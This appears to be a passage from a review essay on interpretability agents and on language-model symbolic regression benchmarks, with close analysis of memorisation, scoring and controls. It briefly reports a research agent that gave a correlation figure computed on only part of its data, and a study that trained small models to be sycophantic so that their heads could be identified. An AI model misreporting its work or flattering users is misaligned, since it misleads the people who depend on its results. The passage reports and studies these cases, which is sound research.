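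FIND's scoring also penalizes missed exceptions only lightly. Suppose a function returns the absolute value of x, except when x is between 40 and 60, where it returns about 64. A program that ignores the exception has an error of only 0.003, so the agent must also report the two ends of the interval. To score descriptions in words, a language model picks which of three input-output pairs fits the description, so guessing succeeds a third of the time. If a function returns a country's capital except for countries in Asia, a description that omits the exception would still lead the model to pair Germany with Berlin.

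The best agent did better than methods that label a fixed set of examples, but it failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. Schwettmann and colleagues found that the descriptions usually captured a function's overall behaviour but missed local details. Some of these details, such as the altered intervals, were easy to find. The intervals were at least 5 wide, so 45 evenly spaced inputs would have hit any of them, and an agent that missed one had chosen its inputs badly. The agents ran on the language models of 2023, so the failure rate is weak evidence about current ones.

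### Experiments on image neurons

Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, applied the idea to real neurons in networks that process images. Their agent, MAIA, used GPT-4V, a language model that also accepts pictures. It ran its experiments by writing short Python programs, which could call these tools:

- One finds the 15 images in a standard collection that activate the neuron most.
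- Another generates new images from a text prompt.
- A third edits an image, for example by adding antelope horns to a horse.
- A fourth asks a fresh copy of GPT-4V, which hasn't seen the earlier experiments, what a set of images has in common.

If a neuron responds to photographs of people in bow ties, MAIA can generate images of a child in a bow tie and a dog in a bow tie to test whether the neuron responds to the tie or the person. To limit confirmation bias, the fresh copy of GPT-4V isn't given MAIA's hypothesis.

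The researchers tested 100 neurons in each of three networks. GPT-4 turned each description into prompts for images that should activate the neuron and images that should not, and the researchers measured the neuron's response to both. MAIA's descriptions beat those of MILAN, an earlier system that labels fixed examples, in all three networks. MAIA's descriptions were often as good as those of human experts, who described a quarter of the neurons using the same tools.

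This test can only rank the descriptions against one another, since the test images come from the descriptions. If MAIA, MILAN and the expert all missed what a neuron responds to, no test image would reveal it. GPT-4V is also much more capable than MILAN, so the comparison doesn't show how much the experiments contributed. Rott Shaham and colleagues add that people still had to steer MAIA away from confirmation bias and from drawing conclusions from a few examples.

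The design is still in use. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes a successor that can reuse the results of earlier experiments in later code. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses MAIA to label visual concepts and makes it conclude after 25 rounds.

### Six circuits that people had already explained

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) compared an agent with its underlying language model prompted only once. They worked with circuits, groups of attention heads and MLP blocks that together perform one task. The best-known circuit, described in GPT-2 by Wang, Variengien and colleagues in 2022, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Some of its heads detect that John appears twice, others keep later heads from attending to John, and the "name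 movers" copy "Mary" to the end.

Haklay and colleagues collected six circuits for which people had published the role of each component. They built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 and gave it one component at a time, with 20 example prompts for the task. The agent could run three kinds of experiment:

- It could look up which tokens a head attends to.
- The logit lens converts a component's output directly into the next tokens that it favours.
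- Activation patching replaces a component's output with its output on a different prompt and measures how the model's prediction changes.

In each round, Claude interprets the latest results, lists three to five hypotheses and designs new experiments to tell them apart. When studying one name mover head, it first noticed that the head attends to the person who isn't giving anything. It then tried other verbs, swapped the order of the names, and replaced the people with companies. Claude concluded that the head attends to the human recipient and makes that person's name more likely as the next word, which is close to the published description.

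The agent averaged 14.2 tool calls and 4.5 rounds per component. In the one-shot version, Claude received results from the same kinds of experiment on ten prompts, with the patching replacements chosen at random, and immediately wrote its description. GPT-5 then matched each description to one of the published ones for that circuit. Both versions agreed fairly well with the human explanations, and neither was consistently better.

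The researchers had already chosen useful experiments for the one-shot version, which may explain part of this result. The scoring was also too coarse to show small improvements, because GPT-5 had to choose among only two to seven published roles. In a circuit that compares years, all four MLP blocks have one role and all eight heads have the other, so a component's type is enough to identify its role. In a circuit that tracks which object is in which box, 40 of the 64 heads have the same role, so assigning that role to every head would be right 62% of the time.

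Some of the published answers are doubtful too. One head in Pythia-160M, a small open model, is labeled a "previous-token head", but the agent didn't consistently find that pattern in its experiments. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent that described this head correctly could lose marks.

Haklay and colleagues argue that the agent still has an advantage because it tests its hypotheses on new kinds of prompt, which the score doesn't count. That is reasonable, but if the extra tests improve the explanations, those explanations should also predict a component's behaviour on new prompts more accurately. Comparing them with published answers doesn't measure this accuracy.

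### What Claude already knew

Haklay and colleagues also asked Claude to describe the circuit for Mary and John without any experiments or web access. It recited the circuit, including the head numbers. For five of the six published roles, it listed all 16 heads correctly and added two wrong entries. The same problem arises when models recite famous equations. GPT-5, the judge, had also partly memorized the circuit.

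The agent's ordinary output gave little sign that Claude knew the published answers. Claude never mentioned that it recognised the task, most of its descriptions didn't use the published terms, and its answers were imperfect. Claude did not recognise the circuit that tracks objects in boxes, but when asked about it, it often guessed a mechanism similar to the published one. A task may therefore be easy to explain without experiments even if the language model has never seen the answer.

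To find out whether Claude used the evidence at all, the researchers mixed scrambled results into the real ones:

evidence = (1 − α) · real result + α · permuted result

A permuted result contains the same numbers in random order, so a head's attention weights end up on the wrong tokens. The share of evidence that is permuted, α, ranges from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Accuracy barely changed up to α = 0.7 and then fell sharply, for both the agent and the one-shot version.

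The real pattern is still visible at α = 0.7, so the good results at that level need not be a sign of memory. Suppose a head puts 0.9 of its attention on the correct name. At α = 0.7, the name keeps at least 0.27, while some random token gets about 0.63. The random token looks more important in one prompt, but it changes from prompt to prompt, so the correct name stands out over ten. At α = 0.9, the name keeps only about 0.09, which is much harder to notice.

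The sharp fall with scrambled evidence rules out that Claude ignored the experiments and recited the paper, but memory may still have made the task much easier. Claude may have used the evidence to choose which of six memorized roles a head plays, and scrambling would disrupt that too. Scrambled results, unlike missing ones, could also have misled Claude even when it had memorized the right answer, because its instructions were to base its conclusions only on the experimental results. A better test would give Claude one head's real results labeled with another head's number. If its description matched the head with that number instead of the results, it would be reciting.

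### Swapping heads instead of asking experts

Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no human answers. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly affect the model. The researchers swap the weights that determine where two heads look (KQ), and separately those that determine what they copy (OV). Each time, they measure how far the model's next-token probabilities move, using the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is 0 if nothing changes. The distance between two heads is the average of the two results:

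dist(h₁, h₂) = ½ (√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV)

Claude had sorted the components into groups according to their descriptions, so the researchers could check whether the heads in each group were close together. They used the silhouette score,

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is a head's average distance to the rest of its group and b its average distance to the nearest other group. If a is 0.1 and b is 0.3, the score is 0.67. A negative score means that the head is closer to another group than to its own. The table shows the average over all heads, with the best run in brackets.

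| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent | One-shot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mary and John, GPT-2 | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 (0.12) | −0.08 (0.21) |
| Mary and John, Pythia | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 (0.15) | 0.00 (0.09) |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 (0.30) | 0.00 (0.30) |
| Colours of objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 (0.05) | 0.02 (0.06) |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 (−0.09) | −0.09 (−0.08) |

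The agent's groups scored better than random ones on every circuit but worse, on average, than the published ones. They scored higher than the one-shot version's groups on two circuits and lower on three, so this test also shows no consistent gain from experiments. Groupings with higher scores tended to agree more with the published groups in every circuit except Pythia, where the rank correlation was only 0.03.

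A good silhouette score doesn't show that the descriptions are right, because a system could sort the heads perfectly and still describe every group wrongly. Even the published groups score at most 0.21, far below the maximum of 1. Either the heads in a group are less alike than their labels suggest, or swapping is a crude test. Heads in different layers receive different inputs, so a swap might do damage even if both heads do the same job. Haklay and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept.

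### Refining descriptions of features

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) reports a clearer gain with a system called InterpAgent, which starts from a one-shot description of a feature and revises it up to four times. For each description, InterpAgent writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not, then records the activations. It ranks the descriptions using seven measures and decides what to change by looking at the measures on which a description does worst.

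| Language model | Features | A revised description ranks first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini | 1,600 | 63.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 300 | 79.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60 | 83.3% |

Chance alone would make these figures high, because up to four revised descriptions compete with one original. If all five were equally good and their scores were independent, a revised one would come first 80% of the time. The revisions resemble one another, which lowers that figure, but it would still be about 50% if they were practically identical. GPT-4o mini's result is therefore compatible with no improvement, and the other two results may be as well. A fairer test would compare the agent's final choice with the original on new texts, or let the one-shot method write five descriptions too.

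Individual cases are more convincing. One feature was originally described as expressions of knowledge and understanding in technology. After testing, all the revised descriptions identified informal French, which the original had missed. For another feature, descriptions as different as computer code and medical research remained nearly tied. InterpAgent reports that such a feature has several meanings, though possibly none of the descriptions is good.

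InterpAgent can also search for features, which a single prompt about a known feature can't do. If a user asks for features related to Spanish, it compares every feature's activations on Spanish and other texts, keeps the features with a large and statistically significant difference, and has a language model screen them. Only 0.2% to 4% of the candidates remain. Most of this work is ordinary statistics, and the language model mainly judges which differences are meaningful.

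### Networks with no published answer

Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, trained new networks, whose circuits Claude Opus 5.5 couldn't recite from memory, and gave the model their weights. In most of the tests, Claude wasn't allowed to run the network, so it had to work out what the network does from the weights alone. The study replicates work by Takehi and colleagues with GPT-6 Astra.

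| Question | Correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| Which head copies repeated text? | 15 of 15 |
| What language did the model train on? | 5 of 15 |
| Which Atari game does the network play? | 14 of 20 |
| Which of two models is sycophantic? | 6 of 6 |
| Is this network untrained? | 10 of 10 |

The first two questions concern the same three small text models, trained on Python code, Japanese in Latin letters, and English. Kundu removed the parts that link the numbers to characters. Claude multiplied the weight matrices of each head and found the induction head every time. For the Python model it also named three heads that hardly copy, but for the Japanese model its answer was exact in all five attempts. Claude can't have answered from memory of these particular networks, although its method of analysis is published.

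On the language question, by contrast, Claude answered "English" all 15 times, which was right only for the English model. It had calculated that the Python model uses many more characters than the others, a useful clue, but still answered "English". If Kundu had tested only the English model, this bias toward "English" would have looked like perfect skill. On the Atari networks, Claude used both analysis and prior knowledge. It correctly found which parts of the console's memory the network relies on, then identified several games by recalling published lists of what each memory location stores.

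The sycophancy test shows most directly what experiments add. Kundu trained three pairs of small Gemma models on the same questions. In each pair, one model learned to give the correct answer and the other to repeat whatever answer the user suggested. Claude identified the sycophantic model every time, both from the weights alone and when it also had a tool for writing texts and seeing where the heads attend. Takehi and colleagues had found that GPT-6 Astra failed all four attempts from the weights alone but succeeded on all three pairs with the attention tool. Claude had the model's vocabulary, which let it see which heads copy answer letters, and GPT-6 Astra may not have had that information.

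The experiments did change which heads Claude identified as the cause of the sycophancy. Kundu checked each named head on 200 new prompts and counted it as confirmed if it attended to the user's suggestion much more in the sycophantic model than in the honest one. This check confirmed all six answers based on the attention tool and none of the six based on weights alone. It favours the tool because it measures attention, whereas Claude's claims from the weights were about copying. Kundu didn't test those claims by switching the heads off. The six confirmed answers are also weaker evidence than they seem, because there were only three pairs of models and Claude tended to name the same head in both attempts on a pair.

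### Checking the research behind the answer

An agent can also reach a plausible conclusion through faulty experiments. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) examined the code and data behind 30 interpretability projects. An agent carried out twenty of them, testing a claim from an established paper in ten and investigating an open question in the other ten. People carried out the remaining ten projects. The researchers built a reviewing agent, MechEvalAgent, which compares a project's plan with its report, reruns the code and tests the findings on new data or models.

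More than 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had at least one coherence failure, such as a conclusion that the results don't support. These figures are high because a single failed checklist item was enough for a project to count, and an item failed if any of three reviews failed it. Many of the failures were missing software packages or tables of numbers with the wrong dimensions, which the research agents often fixed in a later step. Human projects had such errors too, so the figures don't show that agents are less careful than people.

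Other failures affect the findings themselves. One agent studied how GPT-2 predicts acronyms, which is also one of Haklay and colleagues' six tasks. It reported a correlation of 0.66 as a measure of how well its circuit worked, but the rerun gave 0.72. The agent had calculated its figure on only some of its examples, and a reader of the report couldn't have known that the number was unreliable. In another project, the code meant to check whether examples were valid only checked whether they were on a list.

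MechEvalAgent found 67 of the 87 failures that human reviewers found, and 51 that they had missed. It agreed with them on more than 80% of the checks. When it could read only the report, or read the code but not run it, agreement fell to about 45% on average, partly because it marked too many items as failures. The human reviewers were three of the paper's authors, and only one of them reviewed each project, so it isn't known how often two people would have agreed.

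## Does the formula come from the data or from the model's training?

A language model can produce an equation it learned in training instead of inferring it from the data, just as Claude could describe a famous circuit in GPT-2 without running an experiment. A single formula's origin doesn't matter if the formula passes a good test on new data. Kepler's third law predicts the planets' orbits equally well whether a program inferred it or copied it. But the origin matters when researchers use known equations to judge a search method, because a system that reproduces textbook equations from its training may fail on measurements that nobody has explained.

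### When a prior helps

A good prior shortens the search. If the right form has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each proposal, the search needs a million proposals on average. Knowledge of chemistry that raises the chance to one in a thousand cuts the average to a thousand. The new tuning equation for visual neurons appeared among only a few hundred candidates, probably because the stretched exponential is common in other sciences.

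The prior matters most when there are few data. Suppose a chemist has measured how much gas sticks to a surface at only two pressures. A straight line and the Langmuir equation each have two constants, so both can pass exactly through the two points. The chemist still has reason to favour the Langmuir equation, because a surface has room for only so many molecules.

Enough data can outweigh the prior. By Bayes' rule, the odds between two formulas are the prior odds multiplied by how much better one of them predicts the data. Suppose the prior favours the wrong formula by 100 to 1, and each measurement multiplies the odds by 1.1 in favour of the right one. After 10 measurements, the wrong formula is still favoured by about 39 to 1, and the right one becomes more probable only after the 49th.

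Data can also correct misleading labels, as they apparently did when LLM-SR solved the relativistic mass problem. But data can only support a formula that a person or program has already proposed.

### Forms that the model rarely proposes

If each proposal has the same chance p of containing the right form, independently of the others, then n proposals contain it at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

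| Chance per proposal | 1,000 proposals | 10,000 (an LLM-SR run) | 1,000,000 (a FunSearch run) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 63% |

A search that misses the right form still returns its best candidate, and the result gives no sign of the omission.

In practice, each proposal depends on earlier ones because the prompt contains earlier equations. A form that is rare at the start can therefore become likely once the search has found something close to it. But feedback can fail to overcome the model's prior. Song and colleagues' agent tended to move towards certain formulas even when they didn't fit the data better.

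Training can strongly limit what a system finds. In *ERBench*, Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues (2026) tested three transformers that other researchers had trained specifically to turn tables of numbers into formulas. They gave each one points from y = x², first over the range of x used in its training and then over shifted ranges. The transformers recovered x² far less often as the points moved away from the training range. General language models trained on text may not share this weakness.

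PySR has a prior too, since it favours short formulas and can only use the operators on its list. A user can read and extend that list, but a language model's prior is much harder to inspect.

### How LLM-SRBench tries to prevent recitation

Shojaee and colleagues saw signs of recitation when they ran LLM-SR on the Feynman physics equations. The error was low within 20 iterations, whereas a full run has about 2,500. Mixtral also had a lower perplexity on these equations than on problems the researchers had modified, so the textbook versions were easier for it to predict.

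LLM-SRBench, which followed in 2025, uses two methods to prevent this. The first, used for a set called LSR-Transform, rearranges the 100 Feynman equations so that one of the inputs becomes the output. For example, relativistic mass, m = m₀/√(1 − v²/c²), can become a formula for speed, v = c√(1 − m₀²/m²). Shojaee and colleagues kept only rearrangements that algebra software could solve and that did not exceed the typical length of the original equations. They also removed problems that a language model could solve without data, which left 111.

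Methods did much worse on the rearranged equations than on originals of the same length, so familiarity probably explains much of the difference. But a model that has memorized the original equation can use algebra to derive the new version. GPT-4o-mini still gave the correct form for 8 of the 111 problems without being given any data, and stronger models might do so more often. *Learning to Design SR Solvers* (2026) leaves out this set because the equations may still contain clues that a language model can recognize from its training.

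The second method, for a set called LSR-Synth, adds invented terms to familiar ones:

1. GPT-4o lists terms that are common in models of a given process. For a chemical reaction, one is −kA, where A is a concentration.
2. It then invents unusual terms, such as kA²/(1 + βA⁴).
3. Software combines terms of both kinds and checks that it can solve the equation numerically.
4. GPT-4o judges whether the equation is new, and two experts check that it is plausible.

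This gave 128 problems in chemistry, biology, physics and materials science, and the current version has 129. Without data, none of three language models found a correct form in chemistry, biology or materials science, and the best model in physics found only two. The models therefore can't reproduce whole equations in this set from memory.

The invented terms may still suit language models, because a language model invented them. They are the kind of term that GPT-4o writes when asked for something unusual. A form that language models almost never write would be missing from both the benchmark and a language model's search.

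### Scores in 2025 and 2026

In the first tests, LLM-SR with GPT-4o-mini did best on the rearranged equations, finding the correct form for 31.5% of them. PySR reached 38% when Yang and colleagues ran it on the same set, so the LLM-SR result doesn't show that knowledge of physics helped. The LLM-SRBench paper gives 28.1% as the best result on LSR-Synth, but this figure covers only the 25 materials science problems. Across all four fields, no combination of method and language model found the correct form for more than about 14% of the problems.

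GPT-4o judged whether two formulas had the same form. It agreed with human judges on 94.6% of 130 problems, but an error rate of about 5% is large when so few answers are right.

By October 2026, the best systems could fit most of LSR-Synth. *L2G-SR* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that its system, with Llama 3.1 8B as proposer, solved about 86% of the problems: 100% in materials science, 89% in physics, 85% in chemistry and 68% in biology. A problem counts as solved if the predictions are within 1% after the worst 5% are dropped. The system solved 44% of the rearranged equations.

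L2G-SR trains a second network that takes the data and a candidate formula and estimates how many changes would turn the candidate's structure into the hidden formula's. In half of the rounds, the proposer revises a formula with a low estimated distance instead of one with a low error. The second network also has a prior, learned from 92 million pairs of artificial formulas. To prevent recitation, the researchers removed pairs that shared a structure with any formula in the benchmark.

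When Huang and colleagues replaced the estimated distance with ordinary error, the physics result fell from 89% to 74%, with a standard deviation of 11 points between runs. Even 74% is far above the 27% that Zhao and colleagues reached with the same small, old language model, Llama 3.1 8B. Because the model's training is the same in both systems, most of the improvement comes from the software around it, which fits, simplifies and analyses the candidates.

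*Coupled Harness-Model Evolution for Scientific Equation Discovery* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a system that solved 79.1% of LSR-Synth at a tolerance of 1% and 71.3% at 0.1%. GPT-5.5 examines failed searches and writes new numerical tools, and a small open model then learns to use them. Without the tools, the small model solves almost nothing. The researchers developed the tools on LSR-Synth itself, so these scores may overstate the system's performance on new problems. The system also solved 63.8% of a different set based on the Feynman equations, but the language model may have learned those equations in training.

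Few of the proposed formulas have the correct form, even when they fit the data well. The best system in *Learning to Design SR Solvers* found the correct form for 10.3% to 12.7% of LSR-Synth problems, depending on the language model, compared with 5.2% for PySR. Saveliev and colleagues report single-digit percentages for every method they tried on LLM-SRBench, with GPT-5 as the judge. They also had to correct a common mistake in which GPT-5 changed the constants in the true equation. Most of the systems with the best fits have no published figures for form, but the gap between the rates of good fit and correct form is too large for judging errors to explain.

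Another defence against recitation is to keep the formulas secret. ERBench has 1,000 formulas, and participants receive only data generated from them. The problems, data points and variables come in a new random order each time, and participants see only their average scores. A computer checks whether each submitted formula equals the true one, apart from a constant factor or offset. In Kahlmeyer and colleagues' own test, PySR recovered 29%, another genetic program recovered 5%, and the other three symbolic regression programs recovered none.

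ERBench reports no tests of a general-purpose language model. The benchmark could show how well such a model infers formulas from numbers alone, but it can't show how much scientific knowledge helps, because its variables have no names or meanings.

### A fixed library against a language model

An equation can be new even if its parts are familiar. In *Library Reachability in LSR-Synth*, Yao, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested how many of the 129 problems a search can solve with a fixed library instead of a language model.

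For each variable v, the library contains v, v², v³, sin(av), cos(av), exp(av), exp(−av), log(|v| + a), √|v| and |v|ᵃ, where a is a constant to fit. Including products of terms in different variables, the library has 30 terms for two variables and 60 for three. The terms are the same whether the data describe bacteria or springs.

The language model receives the names of the variables, a description of the field and a summary of the data, including ranges and any repeating pattern. It proposes 14 terms, and software adds as many as 20 products of those terms. For semantic blinding, the researchers rename the variables x₁, x₂ and so on, and remove the description but keep the summary of the data.

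The search is the same for every list of terms:

1. It starts with a weighted sum of the input variables.
2. It tries adding each term on the list, and each time refits all the constants from ten starting points.
3. It keeps the term that reduces the error most.
4. It repeats this for up to five rounds, but stops earlier if the fit is almost exact or no term reduces the error by at least 0.1%.

Yao and colleagues ran this four times on each problem, with different samples of up to 800 data points. The table gives the average percentage of problems that met each standard. A problem counts as solved to within 1% if the formula is that accurate on more than 95% of the test points. A near-exact formula has an NMSE below 10⁻⁸ both inside and outside the fitted range. A correct form requires ten out of ten "yes" votes from GPT-OSS-120B.

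| Source of terms | Within 1% | Near-exact | Correct form |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed library | 77.7 | 39.5 | 19.8 |
| Language model | 49.8 | 13.8 | 8.1 |
| Language model, blinded | 41.1 | 6.6 | 2.7 |
| Library and language model | 77.3 | 39.3 | 18.8 |
| Library and blinded language model | 77.7 | 40.9 | 20.2 |
| Polynomials only | 27.5 | 4.7 | 1.6 |
| Polynomials and language model | 58.1 | 16.7 | 10.1 |
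| Polynomials and blinded language model | 49.8 | 11.8 | 5.0 |

Adding the language model's terms to the full library made almost no difference. Over the four runs, the language model alone solved problems to within 1% in 257 cases, and the library also solved 254 of them. In single runs with four other language models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, adding their terms changed the number of solved problems by at most four. Newer language models might propose more useful terms.

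Hiding what the variables meant lowered the language model's result at 1% from 49.8% to 41.1%, so knowing their meaning did help. It helped more with finding the correct form, where the result fell by two thirds without it. But for most of the terms that this knowledge suggested, the library already had the same term or another that worked as well.

The polynomial tests show that the comparison can detect a useful contribution. The polynomial library is smaller, with only whole-number powers of each variable and a few products. One true formula was the sum of a population P and its cube root, which polynomials can't express. The language model proposed Pᵃ, and the optimizer set a to 1/3. Overall, the language model's terms raised the result from 27.5% to 58.1%, and the blinded terms raised it to 49.8%. Most of the gain therefore came from general mathematical choices, such as including exponentials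 and roots, rather than from knowledge of the particular science.

The fixed library did better than every published result that Yao and colleagues list, including the 63.6% from Xia and colleagues' agent. Of the newer systems, Li and colleagues' scored slightly higher than the library, and L2G-SR scored about nine points higher. But the library's search has an advantage because it builds sums of terms, and many LSR-Synth equations are made the same way. PySR has similar operators but has to assemble each term from them, and it solved 29.5%. Yao and colleagues warn that the methods had different budgets, and they don't present the library as a better general method.

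In 26 of the 516 runs, the language model found the correct form and the library did not, but the combined search lost it every time. The search never removes a term, so a different choice in an early round can lead it away from the right formula. Always picking the better of the language model's and the library's separate results would raise the share of correct forms from 19.8% to 24.8%. That would require knowing the true formula, but a better search might keep some of the lost forms.

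Yao and colleagues also tested 15 problems that each depend on one family of operators, such as exponentials or logarithms. They compared removing that family from the library with removing the same number of irrelevant terms. At 1% tolerance, removing the necessary family lowered the success rate by 10 percentage points more (95% confidence interval 0 to 21.7), which they treat as inconclusive. For near-exact formulas, the difference was 20 points (interval 6.7 to 36.7), which is clearer evidence that the library succeeds because it contains the necessary operators.

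When the library lacked the family that the true formula needs, it still solved 53% of these 15 problems to within 1%, but it found near-exact formulas for fewer than 2%. Many formulas made from the wrong parts therefore fall within a 1% tolerance.

Yao and colleagues conclude that a high score on LSR-Synth isn't enough to show that a language model contributed scientific knowledge. A study could test for that contribution by reporting results for the library, the language model and both together on the same problems. A benchmark could also include more problems that standard libraries can't solve. The paper's results apply only to this benchmark and to the libraries and search budgets tested. Yao and colleagues don't claim that language models are useless for symbolic regression, or that LSR-Synth fails to prevent the recitation of whole equations.

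### The same controls for neurons and attention heads

None of the studies of neurons and attention heads discussed earlier made this three-way comparison, so the following is an inference about how it would work for activations. For attention heads, researchers could write a fixed library of perhaps a dozen simple programs, such as ones that attend to the first token, the previous token, earlier copies of the current token, or the token after an earlier copy. A search would choose the best mixture for each head. Researchers could then test whether adding programs from a language model improves the match on held-out text.

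If the language model's programs did no better than a simple library of programs, they could still describe the heads correctly, but the language model would have added little. This could well be true of Hayes and colleagues' results if most of the high scores come from attention sinks. For neurons, a table of the tokens that activate each one would be a good first library, and Foote and colleagues used such a table as a baseline.

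Blinding is harder with text than with equations. Renaming a variable doesn't change the measurements, but the words in a sentence are part of the data. If researchers replaced every word with a code, an induction head would still be recognisable because it depends only on repeated tokens, but a head that finds the subject of a sentence would not be.

A better approach would hide the names of the network and the task and the number of the head, but keep the words unchanged. Even then, the sentence about Mary and John going to the store would reveal which published circuit is under study. The researchers would need new sentences that trigger the same mechanism.

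Researchers should also ask the language model for an explanation before it sees any results, as LLM-SRBench does for equations. Only an improvement over this first answer would count as evidence that the experiments helped. The Mary and John circuit would be a poor test, because Claude's first answer would already be mostly right.

Giving a language model shuffled activations would show what it proposes when there is nothing to find. LeGris and colleagues did something similar when they used correct answers to measure how much their method shortened programs by itself. If the model proposed the same explanations for shuffled and real activations, those explanations would come from the model's prior.

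Kundu trained new networks, so a language model could not recite memorized descriptions of their particular heads. But a new network, like a new equation, can consist of familiar parts. If researchers removed the induction program from the library and a language model put it back, this would show useful knowledge of published work, but not the ability to explain a mechanism that nobody has described. To test that ability, researchers could build a small network around an unusual mechanism of their own and keep the design secret.

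A short search is also most likely to miss unfamiliar mechanisms. Hayes and colleagues' library has 1,664 programs for four networks. If each program a language model wrote had a one-in-a-million chance of being right for some head, a library of that size would have about a 0.2% chance of containing the right one. Otherwise, the head would get the closest familiar program, perhaps with a mediocre score. A longer search, or one with a different proposer, would be most useful on the heads that current programs match badly.

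## If a formula fits, is it what the system computes?

A formula can be right about a system in three separate ways. It is right in prediction if it gives the same outputs as the system, in form if it is the true function apart from the values of its constants, and in mechanism if its steps are the ones the system takes to get from input to output. A good score on data is direct evidence only of prediction.

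Huang and colleagues use sin x and x − x³/6 to show that a formula can predict well over some range without having the right form. At x = 1 the two differ by 0.008, and between −1 and 1 the cubic leaves only about 0.002% of the variance in sin x unexplained. Someone with a few dozen readings in that range, each with an error of about 0.01, would struggle to tell them apart. At x = 4 they differ by about 5.9, because sin x is −0.76 and the cubic is −6.67. A formula can also have the right form and still predict badly. If the true formula is exp(x), then exp(1.05x) has the right form, but at x = 10 its prediction is 65% too high.

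Many programs compute sin x by moving x into a small range and evaluating a polynomial much like this one, with a few more terms. The right formula for their output is sin x, but the polynomial is closer to how they compute it.

### Scoring structure as well as error

A search guided by error alone may keep the cubic and discard a formula that is closer to the right form, so L2G-SR has a second network to assess structure. This network estimates the tree edit distance, which is the amount of editing needed to turn the candidate's tree into the hidden formula's tree, divided by the number of nodes in the hidden formula's tree. Adding, deleting or renaming a node adds 1 to the distance, with a reduction for large branches. Huang and colleagues treat all numbers as identical and ignore the order of terms in sums and products. They also compare the formulas again after multiplying out brackets,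 and keep the smallest distance.

For example, cos(x + y) has four nodes: cos, the plus sign, x and y. If a search finds sin(x + y) instead, changing it to cos(x + y) means renaming one node, so the distance is 1/4. The cubic's tree has seven nodes (a plus sign, x, a multiplication sign, a number, a power, another x and another number), while sin x has two. Changing the cubic to sin x takes six edits, one to rename the plus sign and five to delete the nodes of the cubic term, so the distance is 6/2, or 3.

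| Candidate | Hidden formula | Cheapest edits | Distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| sin(x + y) | cos(x + y) | rename one node | 0.25 |
| x(y + z) | xy + xz | none, after multiplying out | 0 |
| x² sin y | sin y | delete four nodes | 2 |
| x − x³/6 | sin x | rename one node, delete five | 3 |
| (x + y)² | (x + y)³ | none, because both exponents are numbers | 0 |

The last row shows that two formulas can differ even when the distance between them is 0. If the exponent is fixed, no choice of constants turns a square into a cube, so the search must also use the numerical error.

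Huang and colleagues first trained the second network to match tables of numbers with the formulas that had produced them, and then to predict the distance between two formulas, using pairs whose distance they knew. Its estimates are rough. For candidates from real searches, their correlation with the true distance was 0.33 in physics and 0.58 in chemistry. In a separate test on artificial formulas with distances up to 1, the average error was 0.13, and it rose to only 0.23 when the network received the candidate without any data. The estimates therefore depend partly on the candidate's form, regardless of the measurements.

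Even a rough estimate of distance can help the search. In one physics problem, L2G-SR had to choose which of two formulas to revise. The first had an NMSE of 0.048 and an estimated distance of 0.76. The second had an NMSE of 1.02, slightly worse than guessing the average, but an estimated distance of 0.50. A search guided by error would have chosen the first, but L2G-SR chose the second, and the language model's revision of it fitted almost exactly, with an NMSE of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵.

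Across the 44 physics problems, the final formulas had an average true distance of 0.24 from the hidden ones, compared with 0.36 when Huang and colleagues replaced the estimated distance with error. The 0.36 figure varied by about 0.11 between three runs, so the size of the gain is uncertain. If the hidden formula has 20 nodes, a distance of 0.24 means the final formula is still about five edits away. Huang and colleagues warn that a small structural score isn't proof of a physical law.

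### Many explanations for one small network

Neither error nor tree edit distance tests whether a formula is what the system computes. Researchers have to look inside the system to test that, and even then they may find more than one explanation. Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data can determine its parameters uniquely. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, apply this idea to explanations of neural networks and ask whether only one explanation passes the usual tests.

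The networks were small enough for a computer to check every possibility. In the main example, a network with two hidden layers of three neurons computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs A and B is 1. One algorithm for XOR is "A or B, but not both", and another is "A without B, or B without A". Both give the same output for every input, so finding out which one the network uses requires looking inside it.

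Méloux and colleagues tested the two main strategies that researchers use to find a mechanism:

- The circuit-first strategy deletes parts of the network and keeps every remainder, or circuit, that still computes XOR by itself. It then labels each neuron in the circuit with a logic gate, such as AND, that is consistent with the neuron's activations.
- The algorithm-first strategy starts with an algorithm for XOR and looks for neurons that hold its intermediate results. It tests each possible location by changing the neurons' activations.

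The test in the algorithm-first strategy is called an interchange intervention. Suppose a researcher thinks that one neuron holds the result of "A and B", and that the network computes "A or B, but not both". The researcher runs the network on the input (1, 1) and records that neuron's activation, then runs the network on (1, 0) but overwrites the neuron with the recorded activation. In the algorithm, "A or B" and "A and B" now both equal 1, so the output changes from 1 to 0. If the network's output doesn't change too, the neuron doesn't hold "A and B" in the way the algorithm requires.

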